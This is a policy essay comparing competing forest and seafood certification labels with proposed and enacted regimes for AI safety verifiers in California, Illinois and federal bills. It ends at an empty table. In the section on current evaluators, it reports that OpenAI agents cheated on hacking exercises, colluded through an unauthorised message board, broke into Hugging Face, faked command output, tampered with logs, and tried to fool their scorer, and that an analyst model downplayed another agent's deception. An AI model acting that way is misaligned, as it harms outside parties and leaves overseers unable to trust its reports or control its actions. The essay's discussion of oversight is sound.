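Retailers in Germany and the Netherlands still insisted on the MSC, according to the Anchorage Daily News. In 2015 processors expected an unusually large catch while they still had unsold fish from the previous season, and a strong dollar was making exports expensive. That April, ten companies said they would rejoin the MSC while keeping RFM. Stefanie Moreland of Trident Seafoods told Fishermen's News (2015) that some customers accepted either label while others demanded the MSC's.

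The fishery itself had stayed in the MSC. An association of boat owners had taken over as client and seen the fishery through its 2013 recertification, and a few processors had joined the association. One of them, Silver Bay Seafoods, was a growing competitor of the companies that had left. By 2015 Silver Bay led the group that controlled the certificate, which turned down six of the companies that wanted to return, according to SeafoodSource's *ASPA nixes Alaska salmon companies' bid to rejoin MSC*.

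The excluded companies prepared to have the same fishery assessed again. Silver Bay's group then handed the certificate over to a broader trade association, and the number of companies with access rose from 11 to 32. The association's president said the MSC was no longer "a marketing tool to exclude some and include others", according to KDLG's *Bay salmon processors back MSC label group*.

The dispute therefore had little to do with how the boats fished. A forest owner who leaves the FSC can log differently, but Alaska's processors buy salmon from boats that fish under state rules, which applied whichever label the processor used. The processors who left gave up access to some customers, but the MSC could still set conditions for the fishery through the new client.

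As of 2026, Alaska salmon has both certificates. The Alaska Fisheries Development Foundation is the client for both, and the MSC certificate runs until November 2029. The foundation's August 2026 list names 34 companies with access to the MSC label, including Trident and Icicle, two of the companies that left in 2012. Conservation groups objected to the latest MSC recertification, but an adjudicator rejected their case, as SeafoodSource reports in *Alaska salmon recertified to MSC standard after independent adjudicator rejects NGO concerns*.

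RFM is now open to fisheries anywhere in the world. It relaunched in April 2025 as Certified Seafood International and promises an "affordable and effective" programme (Certified Seafood International, 2025). NSF, which sells these audits, says in *CSI seafood certification* that people outside the United States had seen RFM as a purely Alaskan initiative.

### Labels in Iceland and Japan

Opposition to the MSC began long before Alaska's processors left. Foley and Havice (2016), in *The rise of territorial eco-certifications*, trace it to fishing interests in the Nordic countries, who in the late 1990s saw the new council as a "self-appointed judge" of how governments managed their fisheries. In July 1998 Norway asked the FAO, on behalf of the Nordic countries, to look into guidelines for fish labels. The FAO decided not to run or endorse any label, and in 2005 it published minimum criteria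 for all of them.

Under these guidelines, a label needs wide consultation, a way to handle complaints, and independent assessments that use scientific evidence. Its standard must cover the fish stock, the ecosystem and the management of the fishery. Plans for a Nordic label collapsed the same year, but a country that disliked the MSC could now write its own scheme and cite a UN document as its basis. Japan launched Marine Eco-Label Japan in 2007, and Iceland developed Iceland Responsible Fisheries between 2007 and 2009. Industry associations led both, with government help.

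Foley and Havice compared why these schemes arose. The table sorts their findings, and the evidence above on Alaska's hatcheries, by motive.

| Motive | Alaska | Iceland | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Frustration with MSC fees | Wish to avoid expensive verification | Wish for quick, cheap certificates for large and small fishers |
| Control | Wish to protect the Alaska brand and the state's authority | Wish to avoid a "private monopoly on criteria" | Wish for fishers to tell their own story of success |
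| Dislike of campaigners | Fear that they could change the standard at will | Fear that disputes over whaling would spread to cod | Distrust over whaling, which the scheme came to defend |
| Easier rules | Unresolved conditions on hatchery fish | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

The evidence is strongest for cost and control as motives, which promoters of all three schemes mentioned openly. Dislike of campaigners mattered most in the two whaling countries, where neither scheme gave environmental groups a seat. Alaskans shared some of this dislike. At the 2013 hearing, Senator Mark Begich said a WWF Canada video had smeared kinds of fishing gear that the MSC had certified in Alaska (Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Hearing 113-269* (2014)). But the video came out after the processors had left, so it cannot explain their departure.

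Of the possible motives for rival labels, a wish for easier rules is the hardest to test, because Foley and Havice relied heavily on the schemes' own documents and on interviews with people in the industry, and no promoter would advertise a lower standard. The hatchery conditions in Alaska hint at this motive. However, most of the fishery passed the MSC's assessment again in 2013, and Prince William Sound passed later. The processors were not avoiding a standard that the fishery couldn't meet, although they may have resented outsiders setting conditions for it.

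Friend of the Sea does not fit this pattern. It certifies fisheries in many countries, and its founder, Paolo Bray, came from the campaign for dolphin-safe tuna, so neither national control nor dislike of campaigners is a likely motive. In *The false promise of certification*, a report for the campaign group Changing Markets, Brad, Delemare and colleagues (2018) name it and the MSC as the two largest schemes. They would probably abolish Friend of the Sea because it lacks transparency and involves too few outside groups. This criticism of how the scheme works is little evidence of why it began.

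### How the Global Sustainable Seafood Initiative tests a scheme

By the early 2010s a retailer could choose among several seafood labels but had no easy way to compare them. In 2013 seafood companies and GIZ, the German government's development agency, set up and funded the Global Sustainable Seafood Initiative (GSSI) to make the comparison. PEFC lets the forest schemes it endorses share its label, but GSSI only declares that a scheme has met its benchmark, and the scheme keeps its own name and rules.

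GSSI published its benchmark in October 2015 and based it on the FAO's labelling guidelines. The benchmark covers how a scheme governs itself, how it runs its audits and tracks fish through the supply chain, and what its standard requires of a fishery. Independent experts compare the scheme with each requirement, and a committee reviews their findings. The public then has 30 days to comment before GSSI's board decides whether to recognise the scheme.

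RFM was the first scheme GSSI recognised. After a seven-month review, GSSI announced in July 2016 that RFM met all 143 requirements that applied to it, according to Perishable News' *GSSI Recognizes Alaska Responsible Fisheries Management Certification Program*. Iceland's scheme had reached the public-comment stage by that August, Sackton (2016) reported in *Iceland's Responsible Fisheries will become 2nd Certification Scheme to Meet GSSI Benchmarks*. The MSC was recognised in 2017. GSSI says it checks recognised schemes every year, and that five passed under a newer version of the benchmark in 2025.

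### Did recognition make the labels equal?

Supporters of benchmarking can point to the FAO requirements as a minimum standard. A scheme that relied on its members' self-reports, as the SFI first did, could not pass. The benchmark also saves each retailer from becoming an expert in fisheries, which was the problem Walmart described to the Senate. And it may have improved RFM. The version of RFM's standard that passed took effect in January 2016, less than three months after GSSI published its requirements. The timing suggests RFM's owners revised it with the benchmark in mind, but there is no direct evidence of that.

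Benchmarking should also cut duplicate audits, since a fishery needs only one certificate if every buyer accepts every recognised scheme. Yet Alaska salmon still goes through both assessments ten years after RFM passed. The Alaska Fisheries Development Foundation's *MSC Certification of Alaska Salmon* forecasts savings from managing the two certificates together, but these come from having one client, and the foundation could make them without GSSI.

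The case against benchmarking is that a scheme that barely meets the requirements gets the same recognition as one that far exceeds them. The Marine Stewardship Council's *MSC is the first global seafood certification to achieve GSSI recognition* presents the MSC's recognition as confirming "credibility and rigour", and RFM can make the same claim about its own recognition. The new version of LEED handles this better for wood by giving the FSC a higher score than its rivals. Brad and colleagues worry that having many schemes encourages "label shopping", in which companies pick the one that suits them.

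GSSI's recognition of both RFM and the MSC hides differences in how demanding they are, and the size of those differences is hard to judge. RFM has more than 125 clauses and the MSC has 28 scored indicators, but these counts don't measure stringency. Nobody seems to have compared the two schemes issue by issue, as Judge-Lord and colleagues did for the FSC and the SFI.

The buyers' behaviour is somewhat clearer. Walmart accepted RFM before GSSI had a benchmark, so the benchmark cannot have caused that decision. Six months before the benchmark came out, the processors also announced that they wanted to rejoin the MSC. Their press release, which the fishing blog Deckboss reproduced in *Make of it what you will* (2015), cited progress on a common benchmark as a sign that buyers were accepting more than one scheme. This was an odd reason to rejoin the MSC, since the processors would not have needed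 to do so if buyers had treated the labels as equal.

Buyers did not abandon the MSC after GSSI approved its rivals. The MSC had 600 certified fisheries in 2026, while NSF counts 10 for RFM's successor. These totals don't show which labels each retailer accepts, and the MSC might have grown faster without competition, but they suggest that a cheaper label has not driven out the established one. Some customers kept asking for MSC certification, and Alaska's processors kept paying for it. As long as the salmon fishery holds both certificates, it must meet the stricter requirement on each point, so GSSI's recognition of RFM has not exempted it from anything the MSC requires.

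Alaskan officials now have their own complaint about labels that treat unequal fisheries alike. In July 2026 the state's fish and game commissioner wrote to the MSC's Rupert Howes about the planned recertification of Russian pollock from the western Bering Sea. The commissioner argued that the fishery had become less sustainable over the past five years and called its claim to sustainability a "blatant lie" (Alaska Department of Fish and Game, 2026). If the fishery is recertified, its pollock can carry the same MSC label as Alaska's salmon.

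## The emerging market for AI safety verifiers

Forest and fish certifiers set themselves up without government permission, then looked for buyers who would accept their labels. Under most designs for AI verifiers, a government would approve the verifiers before they compete for business.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the fullest account of the idea. Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the AI companies that verifiers would oversee.

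In their model, a government chooses the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this result. Every company in the field must hire one of these regulators, but can switch to another. A regulator might search a company's driving data for risky behaviour or alter the cars' software. If the cars under one regulator crash too often, the government can suspend or revoke its licence.

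A private regulator of this kind both writes rules and checks companies against them, whereas in forestry the FSC writes the rules and separate auditors do the checking. A company that finds its private regulator too strict could therefore change both the rules and the inspector by signing one new contract.

Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because each must deliver the government's chosen result to keep its licence. This works if the government can measure the result, as it can with car accidents, which are common enough to count. But Hadfield and Clark's main example for advanced AI is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and a government can't wait for attacks to happen to measure that risk. They would instead have an expert group decide whether a verifier's tests justify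 "high confidence" that a model doesn't pose this risk.

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the digital-rights group CDT, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want them to. If a type of disaster is rare, a lenient verifier could have as clean a record as a strict one for years.

Hadfield and Clark still prefer their model to the alternatives. Legislatures are too slow to write technical rules for AI. Industry standards bodies have the expertise, but they end up settling questions of fairness and acceptable risk that voters should control. A regulatory market would leave those questions to governments and give investors a reason to pay for better testing tools. A company could also satisfy several countries with different goals by hiring one regulator that all of them had licensed.

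Hadfield and Clark admit that the market could fail. If only two or three companies develop a type of AI, they cannot keep several regulators in business. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, the most capable systems, because so few companies build it. Governments might also neglect their side of the work. Hadfield and Clark point to the credit-rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and to the American aviation regulator's underfunded supervision of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. *Both eyes open* (2023), which turns the proposal into a formal model, asks whether new verifiers would survive or be bought by AI companies.

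On the other hand, a government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Regulators would also have a commercial reason to report rivals that cheat, if they could detect it.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

A second version of the idea makes verification voluntary and rewards developers who choose it. Ball (2025) proposed it in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* while a fellow at Fathom, which later sponsored California's bill on AI verifiers. A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own published standard. A developer could ask one of them for a certificate and would then have an annual audit.

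In return, nobody could sue the developer for harm that users cause by misusing its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers. It would also not apply if, say, a model escaped from the developer's test environment and began defrauding people.

Ball proposes this reward partly out of concern that judges and juries with no expertise in AI might otherwise write the first real safety standards, one lawsuit at a time. Ball also compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners are not liable when a caller commits fraud. But the reward makes a bad certificate more harmful, because a victim of misuse could lose the right to sue a developer whose verifier had been too lenient.

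Ball's main safeguard against lenient verifiers is collective punishment. Suppose developers A and B both choose the most lenient verifier, and B's poorly supervised model causes major harm. The commission can revoke the verifier's licence, and then A loses its legal protection too. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients.

The threat of revoking a verifier's licence is weakest when most of the industry uses one lenient verifier, which is also when the threat matters most. Revocation would expose all those developers to lawsuits, including ones that had done nothing wrong, so a commission might hesitate to do it. Ball calls the power a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct, so moderate leniency could go unpunished.

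Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on California's AI laws. Each of the two proposals therefore has an author who now works for a company that verifiers would assess.

### How California's bill lost its standards

In 2026, California enacted a much reduced version of one of these ideas, the first to become law in the state. As of July, Senate Bill 813 would still have created a seven-member commission to write minimum standards for compliance with state law and advanced standards for safety well beyond it (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Specialist auditors called independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have applied the advanced standards.

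The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge AI in fields as different as healthcare, finance and transport. On 24 August, amendments removed the commission and the instruction to write standards. The Senate accepted the amended bill 37 to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

Under the July version, IVOs would have competed to audit against the same rules, much as the firms that audit for the FSC do. Under the final law, an applicant tells the state's Government Operations Agency which "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use, so IVOs can compete by offering different tests as well as different prices.

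### What the law leaves open to competition

The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements and its criteria for choosing IVOs, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, has enough technical experts and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no minimum level of safety for passing an IVO's tests. The agency could refuse an applicant whose tests are weak, but the law does not specify how to judge this.

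An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result. The company can still respond to a harsh report by hiring a different IVO the next year, and the first IVO knows this. Forest managers can also switch certifiers, and Isman found that they would pay extra for leniency.

No developer has to hire an IVO or have an audit. The law's main incentive is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with a standard "identified under this chapter" is relevant to the case, though not decisive. This is much weaker than the immunity Ball wanted, so fewer developers may seek audits. But a poor audit also does less damage, because the victim can still win.

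The clause gives weight to audits that follow an identified standard, whether or not an IVO performs them. An IVO that used only its own methods might therefore help its clients less in court than an ordinary auditor using an identified standard. If courts read the clause this way, IVOs will have a reason to adopt the same standards, and the variety that the rest of the law permits may not last.

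The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It has to consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. The list omits how systems behaved after an IVO approved them, which is what Hadfield and Clark wanted governments to judge.

Outsiders will also have little information for judging IVOs. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on changes in its funding and governance, but it need not disclose how many companies it assessed or what it found. Isman could compare the strictness of FSC auditors only because the FSC publishes their audit reports.

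A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. It bans anyone not on the register from offering or performing an AI audit, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom signed it on the same day. California therefore has two grades of verifier. Registration allows a firm to do audits, while designation as an IVO marks it as an expert.

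### The software industry's objections

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the August amendments but still opposed the bill. It argued that California should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification, and only then start approving verifiers. It also wanted the state to rely on international standards and existing accreditation systems, and preferred that companies assess their own risks through impact assessments and risk-management programmes.

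The association's best point was that an applicant does not need minimum experience, accreditation from a recognised body or independent evidence that its methods work. The state could therefore endorse organisations of very different quality. Yet the association had just welcomed the removal of the standards that would have given California its own way to measure quality. An international standard could serve the same purpose, but the law only tells the agency to follow existing ones "to the extent practicable".

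The association also warned that the clause about courts could make audits compulsory in practice, because companies would buy them as a defence against lawsuits. It complained that the bill did not specify who identifies a standard or how. The final law does not settle this. Under it, failing to follow a standard does not by itself make a company liable, but a company that never had an audit gets no similar assurance.

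If the association is right about the pressure, IVOs will get some customers under the voluntary law. But a developer may see no reason to pay for an audit if courts give audits little weight.

### Illinois and the federal proposals

Illinois Senate Bill 315, which became law in July 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. This creates demand for audits, but the law does not create a special class of verifier. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

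The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework. Because the developer writes the framework itself, an audit can show that the developer followed it but not that it is strict enough. The management-system rules of the early SFI similarly let timber companies set most of their own targets.

Illinois does better than California on openness. The auditor must report its methods, its staff's conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law. State officials can read the full report, and the developer must publish a summary. California's designation may be most useful in Illinois, since a firm could advertise it when bidding for work there.

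Other states are moving more cautiously. Connecticut plans a pilot with no more than five IVOs. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing AI auditors, and its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) and could suspend or remove them. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. The draft goes further than Illinois by having the IVO judge both whether the developer's safety framework was adequate and whether the developer had complied with the law.

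The table compares the main laws and proposals. In all of them, the developer chooses its verifier and would normally pay for the work.

| | Must developers hire a verifier? | Whose standard applies? | Who can remove a verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark's proposal | Yes | The verifier's, if it achieves the government's chosen result | The licensing government |
| Ball's proposal | No, but certified developers gain legal protection | The verifier's | A government commission |
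| California (law) | No | The verifier's proposed methods, which the state reviews | Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois (law, audits from 2028) | Yes, yearly for large frontier developers | State law and the developer's own framework | No licensing body, though a developer can hire someone else |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year for large frontier developers | The act, with federal standards of practice for verifiers | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

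Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which the Assembly committee quotes at length, would require developers to work with independent evaluators. It recommends paying evaluators with government money or from a pooled fund, so that they do not depend on any one developer. This is close to the central fund that paid auditors in the Gujarat pollution experiment. But under Anthropic's plan the developer would apparently still choose its evaluator, whereas in Gujarat the regulator assigned auditors at random.

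### The verifiers already at work

Some AI developers have hired outside evaluators for years without any law requiring it. Hadfield and Clark name as examples two non-profit research groups, METR and Apollo Research, and a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. Anthropic hired Gryphon in 2023 to test whether its models could help people build biological weapons, and the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte bought Gryphon the following year.

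These organisations test for particular dangers and report what they find. A developer can use several of them for different purposes, so they are not yet rivals as the FSC and the SFI are. Shared rules for AI include more than 20 standards published by an international committee and a voluntary risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But no retailer or public buyer has made one AI verifier's approval a condition of sale, as Walmart once did with the MSC's label. In 2025, business groups opposing AB 1405 told California legislators that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent".

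Evaluators also depend on developers for information. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it concluded that further development along existing trends would pose a low risk of the dangers it examined. It based this conclusion partly on its own tests and partly on OpenAI's statements about the model's training and expected abilities.

METR's inquiry into a serious incident at OpenAI shows how far this dependence can go. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The worst of the attack was from 11 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents had been working on hacking exercises, and about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 joined the attack, mostly to learn how to fool the program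 that scored their work.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found during six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI initially gave them permission for two days, then invited them back twice.

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of computing to read some 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). Most of the computing was used to run GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had carried out roughly 5% of the activity under investigation. The investigators could not query the unreleased model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using it.

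An agreement with OpenAI also limited what the three investigators could examine. According to Greenblatt (2026), who was one of them, they could study how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but could not judge OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's plans to prevent another. Nearly all their data came from one week, although agents had been using such message boards since May.

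Readers disagreed about whether this counted as independent. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on the report argued that METR depended on OpenAI's goodwill for free computing and for access to future incidents. The commenter thought OpenAI had gained good publicity without accepting real scrutiny. Others were glad to have more than the company's own account. Greenblatt called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent.

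The investigators reported that agents had faked the output of commands in more than 7% of the transcripts and had tried to tamper with logs. They also reported that the OpenAI model they used as an analyst had played down another agent's deception. According to the investigators, OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions beyond those noted in the report. There is little sign that OpenAI softened the findings, but it had a large say in which questions the investigators examined.

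California's rule on payment would not have changed any of this, because METR charged no fee. Under the law, the agency must also consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. An inquiry that relied on the company's offices, data and AI models might fail a strict reading of that test, but a loose reading could let the company go on deciding what its verifier may examine. Illinois deals with access more directly by giving auditors a legal right to the material they need, but its first audits are more than a year away.

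## What the precedent does and does not show about AI verifiers

Critics of competing AI verifiers expect a race to the bottom, and forestry and fisheries look like examples of one. Industry-backed labels appeared in both, with rules that environmental groups called weak. The argument from these cases to AI has four premises:

1. Anybody can set up as a verifier.
2. A company chooses who will assess it.
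3. Recognisers, such as buyers and courts, cannot easily tell a strict verifier from a lax one.
4. Lenient verifiers therefore take business from strict ones.

A lenient label can attract companies that would otherwise have had no label, so the public doesn't necessarily end up less protected, contrary to another assumption critics make.

### The premises in forests and fisheries

No one needed permission to start a label in either industry, and the American timber association, European landowners and Alaska's seafood marketing agency all started their own. Getting a label accepted was harder. The British government at first refused to count the SFI and PEFC as proof of sustainability, and GSSI recognises only fish labels that pass its benchmark.

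Companies chose their own schemes and auditors, although large customers could narrow the choice. *Direct targeting as an NGO political strategy* examines why campaigns against individual American forest companies did not bring them into the FSC, which European companies widely adopted. Alaska's salmon processors did return to the MSC, partly because German and Dutch retailers insisted on it.

Bodies that recognise certification schemes could tell them apart when they tried, because schemes publish their rules. The British government scored schemes against the same criteria, and USGBC now gives the FSC more points than its rivals. Auditors were much harder to compare, since all FSC auditors issue the same certificate under the same rules.

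The evidence that leniency wins business is mixed. The forest managers in Isman's study would have paid extra for leniency, but few of them switched auditors. PEFC covers more forest than the FSC but has far fewer chain-of-custody certificates, and Alaska's rival fish label is still much smaller than the MSC's. The FSC and the SFI both made their rules stricter while they were competing.

A leading scheme can also loosen its rules for reasons other than competition with a rival such as PEFC. Mongabay's *Critics say FSC update risks weakening accountability for forest harm* (2025) reports complaints about how the FSC decides which companies count as part of one corporate group. Campaigners fear that a narrower definition will shield parts of large conglomerates from scrutiny, and they say the FSC's review favoured corporate voices.

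The forestry evidence therefore supports the critics' argument better for auditors competing under one rulebook than for competing rulebooks. Many AI verifiers would bring their own tests, so they would act as both scheme and auditor.

### What changes when the product is AI

A government that approves verifiers can keep the worst of them out. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that succeeded the draft Great American AI Act, would have a Commerce Department official license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its assessment plan was adequate.

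The official would have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified fell short of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The IVO could keep its licence, though, by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to make it. This gives a verifier an incentive to document problems. But the bill leaves a lot to judgment, since it calls a risk acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A lenient verifier that got a licence could also advertise that it was licensed.

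Voluntary commitments have no such gate. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if accreditation became standard.

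AI also has very few frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A forest auditor with 200 clients paying equal fees would lose 0.5% of its income if one left. An AI verifier with four such clients would lose 25%, so each developer would have far more power over its verifier than a forest manager has over its auditor.

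The best defence of lenient labels, that they bring in newcomers, is also weaker for AI verifiers. If the law requires every large developer to hire a verifier, there are no newcomers to bring in, and each switch to a more lenient verifier is a loss.

A regulator can watch six companies more closely than thousands of forests. The companies might also watch each other under a proposal described in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), which would make each developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that another causes. The post compares this with the mutual insurers that many large American law firms have formed despite being competitors. No AI developer has yet operated under such a rule.

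Courts and insurers would partly fill the role that retailers fill for wood and fish. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already influence American negligence cases, because courts ask whether a practice is reasonable, not merely whether it is common. If so, developers could not protect themselves from liability just by all choosing the same lenient verifier.

Someone who has bought a plank has almost no motive to expose a bad audit, but a lawyer for a person injured by an AI system has a strong one. This favours strict verifiers. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the victim has to trace it to a particular system. A certificate that counts in the developer's favour could also make the case harder to win.

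AI verifiers do not yet have a label that shoppers know, although Fathom, the group that sponsored California's bill, includes a "gold standard" seal in its model. Shoppers rarely examined forest or fish labels, so their absence removes little scrutiny. The absence of retailers matters more, because campaigners forced timber companies to change by embarrassing Home Depot, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

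Large business customers might take the retailers' place. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage, founder of the auditing institute AVERI, suggests that companies buying AI may demand audits so they know the models work and carry no hidden risks. A bank would surely want to know whether a model leaks customer data, but it has less reason to pay for evidence that the model won't help a stranger make a weapon.

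The companies that develop frontier AI hold most of the evidence about it. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) separates qualities that outsiders can detect through repeated observation, such as whether a system is biased, from "Potemkin attributes" that they can detect only with inside information, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system.

Forests have Potemkin attributes too, but journalists can visit a logging site, look up government fines and check satellite pictures. Nobody outside OpenAI could have reconstructed the Hugging Face attack without OpenAI's records. Secrecy therefore makes lenient verifiers harder to catch in AI than in forestry. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs unredacted records and make them report any important limits on their access, such as those in METR's inquiry at OpenAI. The public would see only redacted versions of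 some documents.

Outsiders who cannot examine the evidence look at the people involved instead. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked METR for its ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI risk. One of the lead investigators in an inquiry at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the inquiry ended.

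Potential rivals also criticise existing evaluations. The head of AI at Booz Allen, a defence contractor that evaluates AI for clients, told Curi that these evaluations lean towards a "performance-only view of the world". This resembles the old dispute over who ran the SFI. A verifier's connections are a good reason to check its work, but they don't show whether the work was lenient.

The methods for testing AI are also changing quickly. The FSC's 2010 American standard lasted until the 2020s because streams and trees change slowly. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

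This is a good argument for letting verifiers compete. If nobody knows the best test for a dangerous ability, several organisations trying different tests will probably learn more than one organisation repeating an official test. But using different tests makes it harder to compare strict and lax verifiers. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* concedes that work in AI assurance "varies enormously". Some providers attack a system to find its weaknesses, some ask doctors or hiring managers to judge it, and others sell software that lets a company run its own tests.

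Cihon and colleagues suggest building certificates around lasting requirements, such as ethics training for developers, and updating the technical criteria as AI changes. That would make a standard more durable, but it would also make it more like the management-system rules that critics disliked in the SFI.

Finally, some harm from AI may be impossible to undo. Forestry and fishing can also cause irreversible harm, such as when loggers destroy the last habitat of a species. But most lax audits in those industries concern damage that a later audit could find and a company could at least partly repair. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, is about incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

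Leniency does more damage when the harm is irreversible, although irreversibility does not make verifiers more lenient. Lawsuits, lost reputation and revoked licences discourage mistakes by punishing them afterwards. If the first serious mistake is a catastrophe, no one in the market has a chance to learn from it. The moderate leniency that the FSC has survived could be intolerable in a verifier that checks whether a model can help build biological weapons.

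There seems to be no study of whether AI developers prefer lenient verifiers, so the critics' fourth premise is still a prediction. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) points to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies issuing securities shopped around for good ratings, which put pressure on the agencies to provide them. This may be a closer precedent than forestry, because a few large agencies depended on repeat business from the institutions they rated. Investors who relied on the ratings were at least risking their own money, but they still did not check the ratings carefully enough.

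### Three pathways for private rules

*Governing AI Through Ethical Standards* (2022), by Auld, Casovan and colleagues, uses the history of private governance to think about AI. Graeme Auld had spent years studying forest certification, and the paper drew its lessons from sustainability schemes, according to Carleton University's *Governing Artificial Intelligence Through Ethical Standards*. The paper describes three pathways by which companies and campaigners use private rules to influence governments.

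In the pathway called "oppose and fend off", private actors use private rules to keep the state out. *Governing AI* (Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues, 2022) explains that companies gain freedom from regulation and some protection for their reputations. Campaigners gain a way to pressure companies directly, without waiting for slow government procedures. The SFI's early aim of improving "the public policy climate" for forestry fits this pathway.

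Under "engage and push", companies and campaigners develop private rules and then urge governments to adopt them, because a state can make competitors follow the same rules. Under "lead and inspire", governments learn from a private scheme that something they had not thought possible can be done, and they can use the scheme as a model. Bolivia's 1996 forestry law, whose requirements are close to the FSC's, may be an example.

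In 2022 Auld and colleagues thought that AI mostly followed "engage and push", which could give the earliest standards a lasting advantage. They saw little evidence of "lead and inspire". But they expected new private standards to keep appearing, for three reasons that the Responsible AI Institute sets out in its summary of the paper:

- Growing demands for AI governance could lead companies and campaigners to prefer private rules to costly state intervention that they thought ineffective.
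- A conspicuous AI failure could draw attention to private experiments and change what people want rules to cover.
- Particular industries, professions and countries could decide that general standards don't suit them and write their own.

Demands for governance have grown, and companies have not opposed all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law that requires audits. But the federal accord is voluntary, and Curi reports that the White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself, so companies did not have to fend off federal regulation.

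The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was the kind of failure that Auld and colleagues had in mind. METR's inquiry followed, and by September several organisations were competing to become trusted evaluators. But the attack cannot explain everything, because legislators had introduced California's bill more than a year earlier.

There is less evidence of industries and places writing their own private standards. The Responsible AI Institute said in its summary that many organisations it worked with wanted rules for their own industries. American states have set different rules, but through laws. AI now has competing verifiers, but nothing quite like the contest between the FSC and SFI labels in forestry.

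Auld and colleagues may have underestimated "lead and inspire". Fathom turned Ball's proposal for private governance into model legislation, and California enacted a much reduced version. The example is imperfect because the proposal came from an essay rather than a working private scheme.

The three reasons are broad enough to fit many outcomes, and the paper was about AI ethics in general rather than catastrophic risk. Casovan and another author, Benjamin Faveri, worked at the Responsible AI Institute, which was developing its own AI certification programme. The paper's framework is more useful for asking why someone is founding a verifier than for predicting how strict it will be.

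### What might keep verifiers strict

People who worry about lenient verifiers have proposed several remedies. Some have much better evidence behind them than others.

| Remedy | Evidence from other industries | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
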